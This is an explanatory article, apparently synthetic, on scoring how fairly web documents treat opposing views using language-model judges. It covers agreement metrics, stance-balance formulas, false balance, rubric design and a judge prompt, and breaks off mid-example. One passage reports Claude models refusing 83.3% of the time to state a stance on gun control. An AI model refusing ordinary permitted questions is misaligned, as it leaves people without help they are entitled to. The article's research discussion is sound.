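# Using language models to score how fairly web documents treat opposing views, at the scale of pretraining corpora

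## What is being scored, and why anyone would score a whole corpus

Viewpoint-fairness scoring uses a language model to rate how fairly a document treats the serious positions on a contested question. For example, someone writing a web page in favour of removing cars from a city centre might give only the reasons for doing so, which makes the page one-sided. The writer might instead practise counterargument engagement, which here means setting out shopkeepers' objections in terms the shopkeepers would accept, answering some of them and conceding the rest. A careful reader can usually tell the two kinds of page apart in a few minutes, but the collections of text used to train language models hold billions of pages, too many for people to score by hand.

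### The corpus, the judge and the student

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The very large body of text used for this stage is called the pretraining corpus. Most of it comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that started in 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 of those snapshots. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) covers 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about a thousand tokens per document. A person reading one document a minute without sleeping would need about 45,000 years to read them all.

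A pretraining corpus is already a selection from the web. To make FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues stripped menus and boilerplate from pages, dropped adult sites and nearly all non-English text, and removed duplicates. Their first filters left 36 trillion tokens, and later steps reduced that to 15 trillion. A fairness score for such a corpus describes only the text that remains, which may differ from the web as a whole.

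A judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to rate a document against written criteria. The criteria and their scale make up the rubric, which can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a manual. The rubric in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) is about 8,000 words long.

A judge's ratings deserve trust only so far as people who apply the same rubric to the same documents arrive at similar ones. Counting matches flatters the judge when one answer dominates. Suppose a judge and a human rater each flag 10 documents out of 100 as one-sided, and their verdicts match on 90 of the 100. That sounds good. But two raters who each flagged a random tenth would match on about 82 anyway, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Chance-corrected agreement takes away this head start. For two raters the usual version is Cohen's kappa:

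κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the raters match and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance. The example gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The lower figure is the more honest one, because judge and human have only five flagged documents in common. Krippendorff's alpha does the same job when there are more than two raters or when some ratings are missing.

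Running a large judge over billions of documents costs too much for most purposes, so the usual remedy is distillation. A large model (the teacher) labels a sample, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce those labels, and the student then scores the whole corpus.

Most later work follows the pattern of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that Penedo and colleagues selected for educational value. They prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5, adding up points criterion by criterion. They then used an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from those numbers. They used 410,000 of the scores for fitting and the other 50,000 for testing. They ran the regression over all of FineWeb and kept the pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, which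 left 1.3 trillion tokens, under a tenth of the original.

The filter improved benchmark scores, the measure developers care about. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for the same model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The method's limits matter more to anyone scoring for a different quality. The student reached an F1 score (a single figure that combines misses and false alarms) of 82% against Llama's labels, which measures how well it copied Llama, not whether those labels were right. The filter also favoured pages on education, history and politics and removed more of those on business, entertainment and travel, although the rubric was about educational value and did not penalise travel writing. A filter for viewpoint fairness could easily have similar side effects.

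Later systems still use a teacher model and a student model, but they give each document more labels. Essential AI used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a half-billion-parameter one as the student, which put twelve labels on every document. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to rate a 447-billion-token corpus on 14 criteria.

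### Four uses for a score

The character of pretraining documents matters partly because there is evidence that models learn more than facts from them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Tice and colleagues found that models behaved better on a variety of measures when pretraining documents described AI systems as aligned, meaning well-behaved by their developers' standards. Documents that described AI systems as misaligned had the opposite effect, and the difference persisted through later training. But this finding concerns what documents assert, so it doesn't settle whether a model trained mostly on one-sided essays comes to argue one-sidedly.

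The least demanding use of a fairness score is an audit. The auditor scores a random sample, reports what share is one-sided, and leaves the corpus unchanged. Existing audits measure a related quantity, political leaning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sorted samples of six training datasets into left, right and neutral. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) used keywords to retrieve documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases from five pretraining corpora, then had a Llama model label their stance.

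An audit of which way a corpus leans, however well done, cannot show how fairly its documents treat opposing views. A corpus made up of a thousand diatribes for gun control and a thousand against it has no lean, yet none of its documents treats the other side fairly. A corpus could also lean hard to one side even though every author in it argues fairly.

Filtering goes further and deletes documents that score below a threshold. Developers can combine several labels in one filter. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) combined conditions on reasoning, educational level and how quickly a page goes out of date, and recovered useful training data from pages that a single quality score had ranked too low. But when they kept only pages not tied to a particular culture, their models improved at mathematics and coding and got slightly worse on MMLU, which they attributed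 to the loss of material on law, social science and regional history. A fairness filter carries a similar risk, because manifestos, sermons and angry newspaper columns are often one-sided, but a model can learn from them what committed people believe and how they express it.

A developer who doesn't want to delete documents can change the sampling weights instead, so that the model trains on some documents more often than others. Peng and colleagues made a document's chance of selection proportional to its rating, then corrected for the mix of sources and subjects. Before those corrections, a page rated 5 is five times as likely to be selected as a page rated 1. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for selecting and upsampling pretraining text with attention to the values in it, including ethical frameworks from many cultures, so that no single group's outlook dominates. Giving extra weight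 to documents that respond to opposing views would be a natural extension, though the developer would still have to judge how much weight to add.

Labels leave the most decisions open, because the annotator only attaches a score to each document and later users decide what to do with it. Someone who wants a chemistry corpus from *Essential-Web v1.0* can write a database query in under 15 minutes. The older method was to train a new classifier and run it over hundreds of millions of pages. Labels can also enter training directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) labels 1.5 trillion tokens with a library of over 33,000 concepts, using a pipeline called Atlas. It then trains a model whose predictions pass partly through those concepts, so that a user can strengthen or weaken individual concepts. Labelling is the cautious choice for a score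 as unproven as viewpoint fairness, because later users can ignore bad labels but cannot recover deleted pages.

### How web documents differ from chatbot answers

Ceron and colleagues observe that most research on political opinions in language models looks at what the models write or how developers adjust it. Grading chatbot answers has some advantages over grading web documents. The grader knows what question was asked, and can ask the same question from the opposing side to see whether it gets the same treatment. The company that runs the chatbot for all its users is also an obvious party to hold to a standard of balance.

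A web document doesn't come with a question, so the judge model has to infer from the text what is in dispute. The document's author, whether a person or a group, has every right to argue a case, so a low score describes the text and is not a criticism of the author. A defence lawyer's brief omits the prosecution's best points by design, and the prosecutor makes them in a separate brief. Similarly, the reply to a blog post may be on another blog, or in a comment thread that the text-extraction software removed.

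Documents also vary in genre, and Idahl and colleagues' rubric distinguishes 18 types of content, including opinion pieces, news reports, reviews, press releases, legal documents and source code. "Fair" can hardly mean the same thing in all of them. A columnist with a very firm position may treat opposing views more fairly than a news report that takes no position but quotes only one side.

Most documents contain no argument. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled leaned left or right, and they had already excluded code and mathematics. This isn't quite the share of documents that deal with a contested question, because their neutral class would also include an evenly balanced article on abortion or a quarrel over how to teach children to read. But recipes, manuals and product listings make up a good deal of the web. If a judge gives a soup recipe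 zero for ignoring opposing arguments, that score is noise, and if 95 of every 100 documents are like the recipe, such scores will largely determine the average. Scoring therefore needs a contestedness check, a first step in which the judge decides whether a document addresses a disputed question, so that only those documents receive a score.

### What annotators have scored so far

Several teams have published the properties that they label across large bodies of web text.

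| Work | Text covered | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 15 trillion tokens | Educational value |
| Peng and colleagues | 447 billion tokens | Accuracy, coherence, creativity, originality, professionalism, sensitivity, topic focus and seven more, one of them an overall score |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 23.6 billion documents | Subject at three levels, document type at two, cognitive process, knowledge domain, reasoning depth, educational level, technical correctness, and two kinds of extraction damage |
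| Varshney and colleagues | 14 million documents | The *Essential-Web* labels plus timeliness and cultural specificity |
| Idahl and colleagues | 3 billion documents | 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value, reasoning, commercial bias, audience, safety, personal data and region |

No entry in these lists is named viewpoint fairness, one-sidedness or counterargument engagement. The closest are three labels in the rubric of Idahl and colleagues, but none of them captures how fairly a text treats opposing views. The highest grade for reasoning mentions considering "multiple perspectives or variables", but only as one sign among several, and a mathematical proof that addresses no opposing view earns the same grade. The commercial-bias property covers whether a text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, which is counterargument engagement for things on sale, so a one-sided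 political pamphlet with nothing to sell could pass. The label for opinion pieces marks a text as persuasive, whether the columnist spends half the page on the best opposing case or never mentions it.

Atlas is harder to classify, because its library of 33,000 concepts may well include something like persuasion or rebuttal. But Madsen and colleagues label short chunks, around 150 tokens for ordinary web text, and each label records whether a concept is present in that chunk. Fairness depends on how a whole document treats opposing views, and a document may answer an objection six paragraphs after raising it.

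Four queries on the preprint server arXiv found no corpus that anyone had scored for one-sidedness or counterargument engagement. Only one of the queries used those terms, all four covered only papers from 2025 onwards, and none covered the wider web, the news or the description pages of datasets on hosting sites. The search could easily have missed an older project. It could also have missed a private one, since developers often treat their curation choices as trade secrets, as Penedo and colleagues point out.

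## Deciding what counts as fair treatment of opposing views

"Fairness" has several meanings in ordinary use, so someone has to define it before prompting a judge to rate it. In the earlier page in favour of removing cars from a city centre, the author might misstate the shopkeepers' objection, state it accurately without responding to it, or answer it well while calling the shopkeepers greedy. Two careful raters could understand any of these versions correctly and still score it differently, because one was judging accuracy and the other tone.

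### Six qualities that "fair" runs together

A page can have some of the following qualities and lack others. The last column gives an example of a page that has the quality and still treats the other side badly.

| Quality | Question for the judge | A page that passes and is still unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the author give any argument for the other side? | Nine reasons in favour, one feeble objection |
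| Stance balance | Are there similar numbers of arguments on each side? | Four strong arguments set against four silly ones |
| Accuracy | Would the other side recognise its own argument? | An objection stated well, then ignored |
| Response | Does the author answer the argument or concede it? | A thorough answer to something nobody believes |
| Neutral wording | Does the author describe both sides in similar language? | A calm page that quotes only one side |
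| Proportion | Does each position get room in line with its evidence? | A weak view gets one short paragraph, which misstates it |

Counterargument engagement combines accuracy and response. One-sidedness is mostly a matter of presence and balance.

The list leaves out truthfulness because a writer can be one-sided without stating anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that write answers from documents they look up. Part of its remedy is to instruct the model not to accept a document's conclusion just because the document is longer or more strongly worded. The same instruction could help a model that scores fairness.

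Ordinary readers don't seem to distinguish fairness from approval. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers to questions on 20 divisive political issues. They rated each answer on separate statements about approval, bias, fairness, how well it summed up the issue, and whether it included their own view. The ratings all rose and fell together, as they had in earlier surveys about the credibility of news. Participants also rated an answer that argued only for their own side as about as fair as one that gave each side a paragraph. The average difference was at most 2%, in favour of the one-sided answer. So if a rubric's only instruction is to "score fairness", raters will probably score something close to approval.

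### Leaving out a side, leaving out an aspect

In *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*, the philosopher Peter Suber defines the fallacy as giving reasons for a thesis without considering the reasons against it, or giving reasons against an opposing view without considering the reasons for it.

*One-sided arguments* (van Laar, 2005) distinguishes two meanings of "side": a position opposed to another position, and an aspect of a subject. Someone who argues for a car ban and never mentions that anybody opposes it has left out a side in the first sense. Someone who sets out both positions, but only as they bear on air quality, has left out sides in the second sense, such as deliveries, disabled access and shop takings. A judge can often spot a missing position from the text alone, but to notice a missing aspect it has to know from elsewhere what else people argue about in debates over car bans.

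Van Laar makes the idea precise by treating an argument as one half of a conversation. A protagonist defends a claim to an antagonist, who already accepts certain things and may challenge everything else, including the step from a reason to its conclusion. The argument is one-sided at a given point if the antagonist still has a legitimate challenge that the protagonist hasn't met. The same page can therefore be one-sided for a shopkeeper but not for a member of the cycling club, who already accepts most of its premises. So a rubric has to specify a reader, and "an informed person who holds the opposing view" is probably the most useful choice.

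In his account, one-sidedness becomes a fallacy only when the arguer also claims to have settled the matter. His example is from 2002, when the US government presented a shipment of metal tubes as irrefutable evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear scientists had objected that the tubes were too narrow, too thick and too long for uranium centrifuges, and seemed suitable for rockets. Officials could have offered the tubes as one piece of evidence among others without committing any fallacy.

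Many questions also have more than two positions. In van Laar's view, an author who refutes an implausible rival position but neglects a better one is still unbalanced. The car-ban page might contain a strong rebuttal of the case for unlimited parking but no mention of the proposal to charge drivers a fee. A judge that checks only whether the page addresses "the other side" would miss this omission.

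### An early attempt to detect missing opposition

Well before large language models could do it, researchers tried to automate the simplest of these checks, which is whether a text contains at least one opposing argument. *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) used 402 short essays in which annotators had already marked every argument as supporting or opposing the author's position. Of these essays, 251 (62.4%) had no opposing arguments. Three people independently annotated 80 of the essays and agreed on 90% of them. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.79, which is high for a judgement of this kind.

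Their classifier used individual words, grammatical patterns and a list of 47 phrases that signal a change of direction. It classified 75.6% of the essays correctly, only 4.5 percentage points more than the 71.1% achieved by a much simpler rule, which marked an essay as containing opposition if the writer used the word "Admittedly" or the phrase "argue that". Always guessing "no opposing argument" would have been right 62.4% of the time, and pairs of human annotators reached about 90%.

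The classifier's errors show why word-spotting reached its limit. In every run, it missed the opposing argument in the same 29 essays because the writers hadn't introduced it with a signal word. It also found an opposing argument where there was none in another 14 essays every time, mostly because the writers used words such as "but" for some other purpose. A modern judge should make fewer of these errors, since it doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

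Later work measures more than whether opposing views are present. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, used small language models to divide school essays into arguments, sort the arguments by type and rate their quality. With further training, the models beat earlier methods at dividing and sorting, but prompting them with a few examples only matched earlier methods at rating quality. Finding an argument may be easier than judging how good it is. If so, it will be harder to score whether a document describes opposing views accurately and responds to them than whether it includes them.

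Checking only whether a document mentions an opposing view is a very weak test of fairness. An essay with a dozen arguments for school uniforms and one cursory objection passes, and so does an essay that spends half its length on the case against them.

### Counting the arguments on each side

The obvious next step is to count. Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Bias*, define the stance balance of a text as the absolute difference between its number of arguments for a proposition and its number against:

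stance balance = |pro − con|

A larger number means a less balanced text, despite the name. A page with six arguments for the car ban and two against scores |6 − 2| = 4, while a page with four on each side scores 0.

Palomino and colleagues built every text in their study, a crowd experiment on whether readers notice imbalance, out of exactly four arguments, so the scores were comparable as they stood. Web pages vary too much in length for that. A long report with 40 arguments for and 36 against also scores 4, though few people would call it lopsided. Dividing by the total number of arguments fixes this:

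relative imbalance = |pro − con| / (pro + con)

Dividing the difference between the two sides' argument counts by their total gives the page with six and two a score of 4/8 = 0.5, and the long report 4/76, or about 0.05. The scale runs from 0 for equal numbers to 1 for a text with arguments on one side only. A soup recipe has no arguments, so the difference alone gives it 0, a perfect score, and the divided score is undefined because the total is zero. The contestedness check therefore has to come before scoring with either formula.

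A more serious weakness is that the count ignores whether the opposing arguments are represented fairly. Suppose the two opposing arguments on the car-ban page are that shopkeepers think customers are too lazy to walk, and that drivers care about nothing except their cars. Both are straw men, distortions set up because they are easy to refute. The page still scores 0.5, the same as if the author had printed the shopkeepers' sales figures and taken them seriously. The author could even reach a perfect 0 by inventing four more straw men. A page that gives six arguments in favour and then spends half its length on a single strong objection scores 5/7, or about 0.71, so the formula rates it as less balanced than the straw-man page even though it is more honest.

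Palomino and colleagues acknowledge that a text can also be biased by the aspects it covers, the strength of its arguments, the logical links between them and loaded language, none of which their measure includes. The count also depends on what a reader treats as one argument. A reader who sees three arguments about pollution will get a different total from a reader who sees one argument with three examples. The count is useful because anyone can check it against the page, but it is best kept as a supporting figure.

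### Stating an objection, answering it, conceding it

The main thing the count leaves out is how the author responds to an opposing argument. *Argument Collapse* (2026) distinguishes three cases in its scheme for labelling the paragraphs of an essay. In a counterclaim paragraph, the author presents an opposing position without taking a stand against it there. In a rebuttal the author disputes the opposing point, and in a concession the author grants some of it. The instructions warn annotators not to label a counterclaim paragraph as support for the essay's thesis just because the author refutes its contents later.

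Other schemes use the same words differently. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) uses "counterargument" for the opposing view and "rebuttal" for the response to it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which describes a chatbot that helps students revise their essays, uses "rebuttal" for the opposing reasoning itself. A judge prompted to count rebuttals would therefore count objections under the second scheme and replies to objections under the first. A rubric that uses the word needs to define it, but plain phrases such as "states an opposing argument" and "answers it" avoid the ambiguity.

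Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, who held that we should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". That is a demanding standard for how a web page states an objection. The test in the table is whether the other side would recognise the argument as its own, which is easier to apply and rules out the straw men.

A document should get as much credit for conceding an objection as for answering it, because some objections are correct. If a car ban would make life harder for people who can't walk far, the fair response is to say so, and an author who gives a clever reply instead has arguably treated the objection worse. Van Laar notes that acknowledging an opponent's strong points makes an argument more balanced, or at least makes it look that way, though his formal model leaves this out.

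### When equal treatment misleads

Giving the other side more room doesn't always make a document fairer. False balance means giving a poorly supported position as much room or credit as a well supported one, which leaves readers with a wrong idea of where the evidence points. The standard example is news coverage of climate change. In their 2004 study "Balance as bias", Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how prominent American newspapers reported global warming.

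A health agency writing about whether a vaccine causes autism might state the claim in two sentences, explain in ten paragraphs why the evidence is against it, and conclude that the vaccine is safe. The two sides get unequal space, but the agency has stated the opposing claim, answered it, and given it about as much room as its evidence warrants. A rubric that rewarded equal space would score this page lower than one that presented the question as an open debate, which would be a bad result for anyone who plans to train a model on the higher-scoring pages.

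The same page may go on to argue that schools should require the vaccine. This is a value question, because people who accept all the same evidence can still disagree about how much weight to give parental choice against the protection of other children. Stray and colleagues use this distinction to choose their issues, so they include whether to favour carbon taxes but exclude whether climate change is happening. They call an answer to a value question neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. Their two-paragraph balanced answers came closest, with average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side.

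A judge should first work out which question is in dispute and whether evidence could settle it. If evidence could settle it, giving views space in proportion to their support matters more than giving them equal space. If the dispute is about values, a low count on one side is a better sign of unfairness. Many pages contain both kinds of question, and the judge has to rate them separately for the score to mean much.

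Some readers reject the distinction. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of the other side appearing at all. A rubric can't satisfy these readers and shouldn't try, but some of the human raters will share their view.

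Scoring proportion also depends more on the judge's existing beliefs than scoring the other qualities does, because the judge must decide how strong the evidence is before deciding how much room a view deserves. A judge with a political lean could easily mistake its own opinion for the state of the evidence. False balance may also be hard to detect on a short scale. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) used a judge to rate false balance from 0 to 3 in language models' answers to users who were sceptical of science. The ratings stayed near the bottom however sceptical the user was. The paper attributes this to a scale too coarse to register the change, which may be right, but a finer measure that tracked particular kinds of wording found no rise in false-balance language either, so there may have been little to detect.

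### Four more hard cases

The language model should score a document's text and not infer the score from its genre. Some legal briefs, for example, leave out everything that hurts the client, while others answer the opposing arguments one by one because the court will hear them anyway. The second kind deserves a high score for response even though its conclusion was never in doubt.

Party manifestos usually mention their opponents to blame them. A sentence like "our rivals would let village hospitals close" refers to the other side but gives none of its reasons. A judge that loosely checks whether an opposing argument is present might count it. Under a stricter rubric, an opposing argument counts only if the author includes a reason that someone on that side would actually give, and most manifestos would score near the bottom.

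A debate transcript has the opposite profile. If both speakers get equal time, the counts should be nearly equal, even when each speaker misrepresents the other throughout. Since the transcript has no single author, the judge could score it as a whole, which presents both cases, or score each speaker's part separately, as two one-sided texts. Scoring the whole document seems more sensible for pretraining data, because the corpus contains whole documents. But a transcript should still score lower for accuracy if neither speaker describes the other's view correctly.

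If a short news report neutrally quotes a minister saying a new bypass will cut traffic, and quotes no one else, it contains one argument for the bypass and none against. Its relative imbalance is therefore 1, the same as for a furious diatribe. The score is correct in a narrow sense, but it rests on a single argument, and the minister's critics may not yet have spoken when the report was published. A rubric could require at least three or four arguments for an imbalance score and mark texts with fewer as too thin to rate. A long report is more seriously unfair if it gives one side eight paragraphs of quotes and data and the other only the sentence "Critics disagreed."

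### Should advocacy score low?

A rubric has to specify how to score advocacy such as briefs and manifestos, because much of the argument on the web is advocacy of some kind.

The best argument for scoring advocacy low is that the score describes the text, and the text leaves the other side out. Suber adds that people can find something to say for almost any thesis, so a reader who has heard only the case in favour has learned little about whether the thesis is true. Exempting advocacy would also force the judge to decide what counts as advocacy. It might classify a campaign group's report as research if the conclusion matched its own bias and as lobbying if it didn't, which would introduce the bias that the score is supposed to avoid.

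The best argument against penalising one-sided documents starts from how people settle disputes. Van Laar argues that one-sidedness can be legitimate because nobody can deal with every possible objection, and because we often expect an arguer to speak for one side. He adds that making each party anticipate all the criticisms during the discussion would upset a useful division of labour, in which one party makes the case and the other finds its weak points. On this view, a low score penalises the advocate for not doing the opponent's job. The risk in filtering out manifestos and sermons is another reason not to penalise one-sidedness.

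The second argument is strong, but it concerns what to do with a low score, not whether the score is accurate. A reasonable compromise is to give advocacy the low engagement score it earns, record the genre in a separate label, and avoid calling the result "unfair". The judge can also note whether the author claims to have settled the question, since van Laar would start to speak of a fallacy at that point.

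### Fair documents and a fair corpus

If advocates may leave it to their opponents to make the opposing case, fairness might be a property of the whole collection rather than of each document. Fifty essays that argue only for the car ban and fifty that argue only against it are balanced as a set, like the opposed diatribes on gun control.

A signed version of the count shows this. Let s = (pro − con) / (pro + con) for each document, so that s is +1 when all the arguments are in favour and −1 when all are against. The average of |s| measures how one-sided a typical document is, and the absolute value of the average of s measures how far the corpus tilts. For the hundred essays, the first figure is 1 and the second is 0. The second can never be larger than the first, because documents on opposite sides cancel out when s is averaged. The two are equal when every document tilts the same way,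 so a hundred essays that each had six arguments for the ban and two against would give 0.5 on both measures.

Calculating balance only makes sense for one question at a time. Fifty essays in favour of gun control don't balance fifty essays against a car ban, even if they would cancel out on a single left-right scale.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, built a collection on this pattern. For each of 3,996 debate questions, they had a language model write eight articles, four from each side, so each set is balanced although every article in it takes a side. They were studying search engines, where the order of the articles matters because people mostly read the top results. On their measure of bias, which runs from 0 to 1, a list with three articles for capitalism followed by three for socialism gets the worst possible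 score. Developers usually shuffle their training documents, so position should matter much less in a pretraining corpus. But the corpus could still become unbalanced if the model trains on one side's documents more often, for example because that side's fifty essays each appear on ten websites and nobody removes the copies.

A corpus of one-sided essays from opposing sides may be enough to teach a model the arguments for both views. But a developer who also wants to train it on examples of writers accurately stating an opponent's point and then conceding it needs to score each document as well.

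### How much the definition changes the scores

The choice of definition would matter less if raters gave similar scores whichever definition they were given. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this, on media bias in news articles, which is closely related to viewpoint fairness.

They chose four categories of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context. For each category they defined three concepts. The political concepts are favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a party, selective coverage of issues, and framing that pushes readers towards one interpretation. The context concepts are leaving out relevant facts, giving one side's sources less space or weaker treatment, and adding irrelevant emotional details. The second context concept, which they call asymmetric source treatment, comes closest to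 viewpoint fairness, and they trace it to the Boykoffs' study of climate coverage. They wrote a short definition of each concept with one example and a long definition with more explanation and three examples, for a total of 24 definitions.

The 354 participants, all U.S. residents, each read six of 300 articles and rated how much each one showed the four kinds of bias, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each participant saw only one definition of each kind, so nobody could compare definitions and guess the purpose of the study. This produced 8,496 ratings. Four language models rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions, producing another 28,800.

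The choice of concept changed people's ratings in every category, though only slightly for political and context bias. It affected the models' ratings more than people's in 15 of the 16 comparisons, all except Llama on gender bias. In the table, "variation explained" is the share of the total variation in ratings associated with the choice of concept, and "largest gap" is the largest difference between the average ratings under any two of the three concepts, in points on the six-point scale.

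| Rater | Political: variation explained | Political: largest gap | Context: variation explained | Context: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.19 | 0.4% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0.76 | 4.5% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 0.40 | 7.5% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.50 | 4.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9% | 0.37 | 15.0% | 0.71 |

Gaps are a safer way to compare people with models than shares of variation, because people's ratings are noisier, which makes any share of their variation look smaller. The models' gaps on context bias were still about three and a half times as large as people's.

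The length of the definition mattered much less. The longer version changed people's ratings only for linguistic bias, by about a quarter of a point. It had a few small effects on the models' ratings, and for context bias it moved Llama's and Qwen's ratings in opposite directions. This result is narrow, though, because the longer definitions repeated the same idea with more examples, and Wessel and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases and exclusions. Adding those might well change the scores, because they change what the definition covers.

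People who had the same definition often disagreed. Where two or more participants had rated the same article under the same definition, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. People seem to already share an idea of political bias, and changing the definition hardly affects it. Their ratings of context bias agreed little and also changed little with the wording, most likely because each rater fills the gaps in the definition differently. The alpha of 0.18 pools all three context concepts, so agreement on asymmetric source treatment alone could be higher or lower.

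Wessel and colleagues suggest that people fall back on a general sense of "bias" while models follow the wording they are given. That helps if the rubric describes exactly the quality the developer wants. Otherwise, the judge will consistently apply the wrong definition, and its consistency can be mistaken for reliability. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of the same articles correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, but the correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it didn't indicate when a change of definition had moved a score. All four models are smaller or older than the strongest now available, and newer models may behave differently.

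A team that wants to score viewpoint fairness should therefore choose one quality, define it in words that a stranger could apply, and publish the exact definition. Counterargument engagement is probably the best main choice, since pages that attack straw men fail it and the vaccine page passes. Wessel and colleagues also recommend annotating with at least two conceptually different definitions and reporting how far the results differ. Asymmetric source treatment would make a good second definition, because it will give a different result for some important pages, such as a column with one careful paragraph answering the best objection and ten on its own case. If 30% of a sample counts as one-sided under the first definition and 45% under the second, the team should publish both figures.

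## Writing the prompt, and controlling for which side is named first

If the prompt is only "rate this page for counterargument engagement from 1 to 5", the judge must decide for itself whether the page is about a disputed question, what the positions are, and how much credit an answered objection earns. Two runs may differ on any of these decisions, and the score alone doesn't show which. A better prompt makes the judge take the decisions one at a time and write each one down before it gives a score.

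### The prompt, step by step

The prompt below splits the work into two calls to the model.

```
CALL 1
1. Does the author argue about a question on which informed people
   disagree? If not, return "not applicable" and stop.
2. State the question in words that both sides would accept. Could
   evidence settle it, does it depend on values, or both?
3. State each serious position in one sentence. Which one does the
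   author take, if any?
```

CALL 2
4. For each position, copy out word for word every passage that
   gives a reason for it.
5. Read the attached list of objections to the author's position.
   Mark each one: absent, mentioned, misstated, answered, conceded.
6. Only now give a score from 1 to 5, using the rubric.
```

Step 1 is the contestedness check, and most web pages go no further. The model may refuse to judge a few pages. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models for their own stance on contentious American issues, and Anthropic's Claude models refused 83.3% of the time on gun control. They refused far less once the prompt contained any arguments. Pages that reach the judge usually contain some, so refusals should be rare, but the program that collects the results should record them separately from "not applicable". Otherwise the most heated pages would be excluded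 from the data along with pages that have no contested issue, such as recipes.

The question in step 2 needs neutral wording because one like "Should the city protect tenants from greedy landlords?" already takes a side. Triedman and Shmatikov had a language model rewrite their questions to fit six neutral templates for this reason. They kept only questions of opinion, but a web corpus contains factual disputes too, so in step 2 the model also identifies the kind of question.

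Between the two calls, a program decides which position to list first. If the judge named the positions and scored the page in a single call, it would probably put the author's side first every time, and nobody could vary the order to see whether it mattered.

Because step 4 requires exact quotations, a program can search the document for every quoted passage and reject any mark that rests on a sentence the judge made up. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) similarly requires the judge to quote the exact statements that represent each side on every point where two debaters clash.

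The judge needs a list of possible objections to identify which ones a page leaves out. It should write the list from the question alone, because a list written while looking at the page is likely to favour the objections the page contains. For a question that comes up on thousands of pages, a team can write the list once, have people from both sides correct it, and reuse it. The list starts with the objection that opponents consider most important. If the author takes no position, the list covers the side with fewer passages.

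The marks need definitions too. "Mentioned" means that the author states the objection accurately and doesn't respond. "Answered" means that the author gives a reason against it, and "conceded" that the author grants at least part of it. An objection is "misstated" if an informed opponent would not recognise it, and this mark overrides the others, so a clever answer to a straw man earns nothing. The score then follows from the marks:

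| Score | What the author does |
|---|---|
| 1 | States no objection accurately |
| 2 | States at least one objection accurately, but answers and concedes none |
| 3 | Answers or concedes at least one objection, but misstates another or fails to deal with the main one |
| 4 | Answers or concedes the main objection and misstates none, but leaves half or more of the others out or without a response |
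| 5 | Answers or concedes the main objection and most of the others, and misstates none |
| Not applicable | Does not argue about a disputed question |

### A blog post on rent control

In an invented blog post, a writer wants the city to limit yearly rent increases. She gives six reasons: tenants could plan their budgets, children could stay at their schools, older people could stay near their friends, nurses could live near the hospital, landlords would stop pocketing the gains from a publicly funded tram line, and tenants could ask for repairs without fearing a rent rise in return.

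She then turns to two objections. Builders may put up fewer flats, she admits, and she answers that the limit would exempt new blocks for 20 years. She also writes that landlords are threatening to let their buildings rot out of spite. What landlords in fact argue is that limited rents may not cover the cost of repairs. The judge's record might look like this, without the six supporting passages:

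```
{
  "question": "Should the city limit yearly rent increases?",
  "settled_by": "evidence and values",
  "position_1": "The city should limit yearly rent increases.",
  "position_2": "The city should not limit yearly rent increases.",
  "author_takes": "position_1",
  "arguments_for": 6,
  "arguments_against": 2,
  "objections": [
    {"objection": "Builders will put up fewer flats",
     "mark": "answered",
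     "quote": "Builders need a return, so new blocks are exempt for 20 years."},
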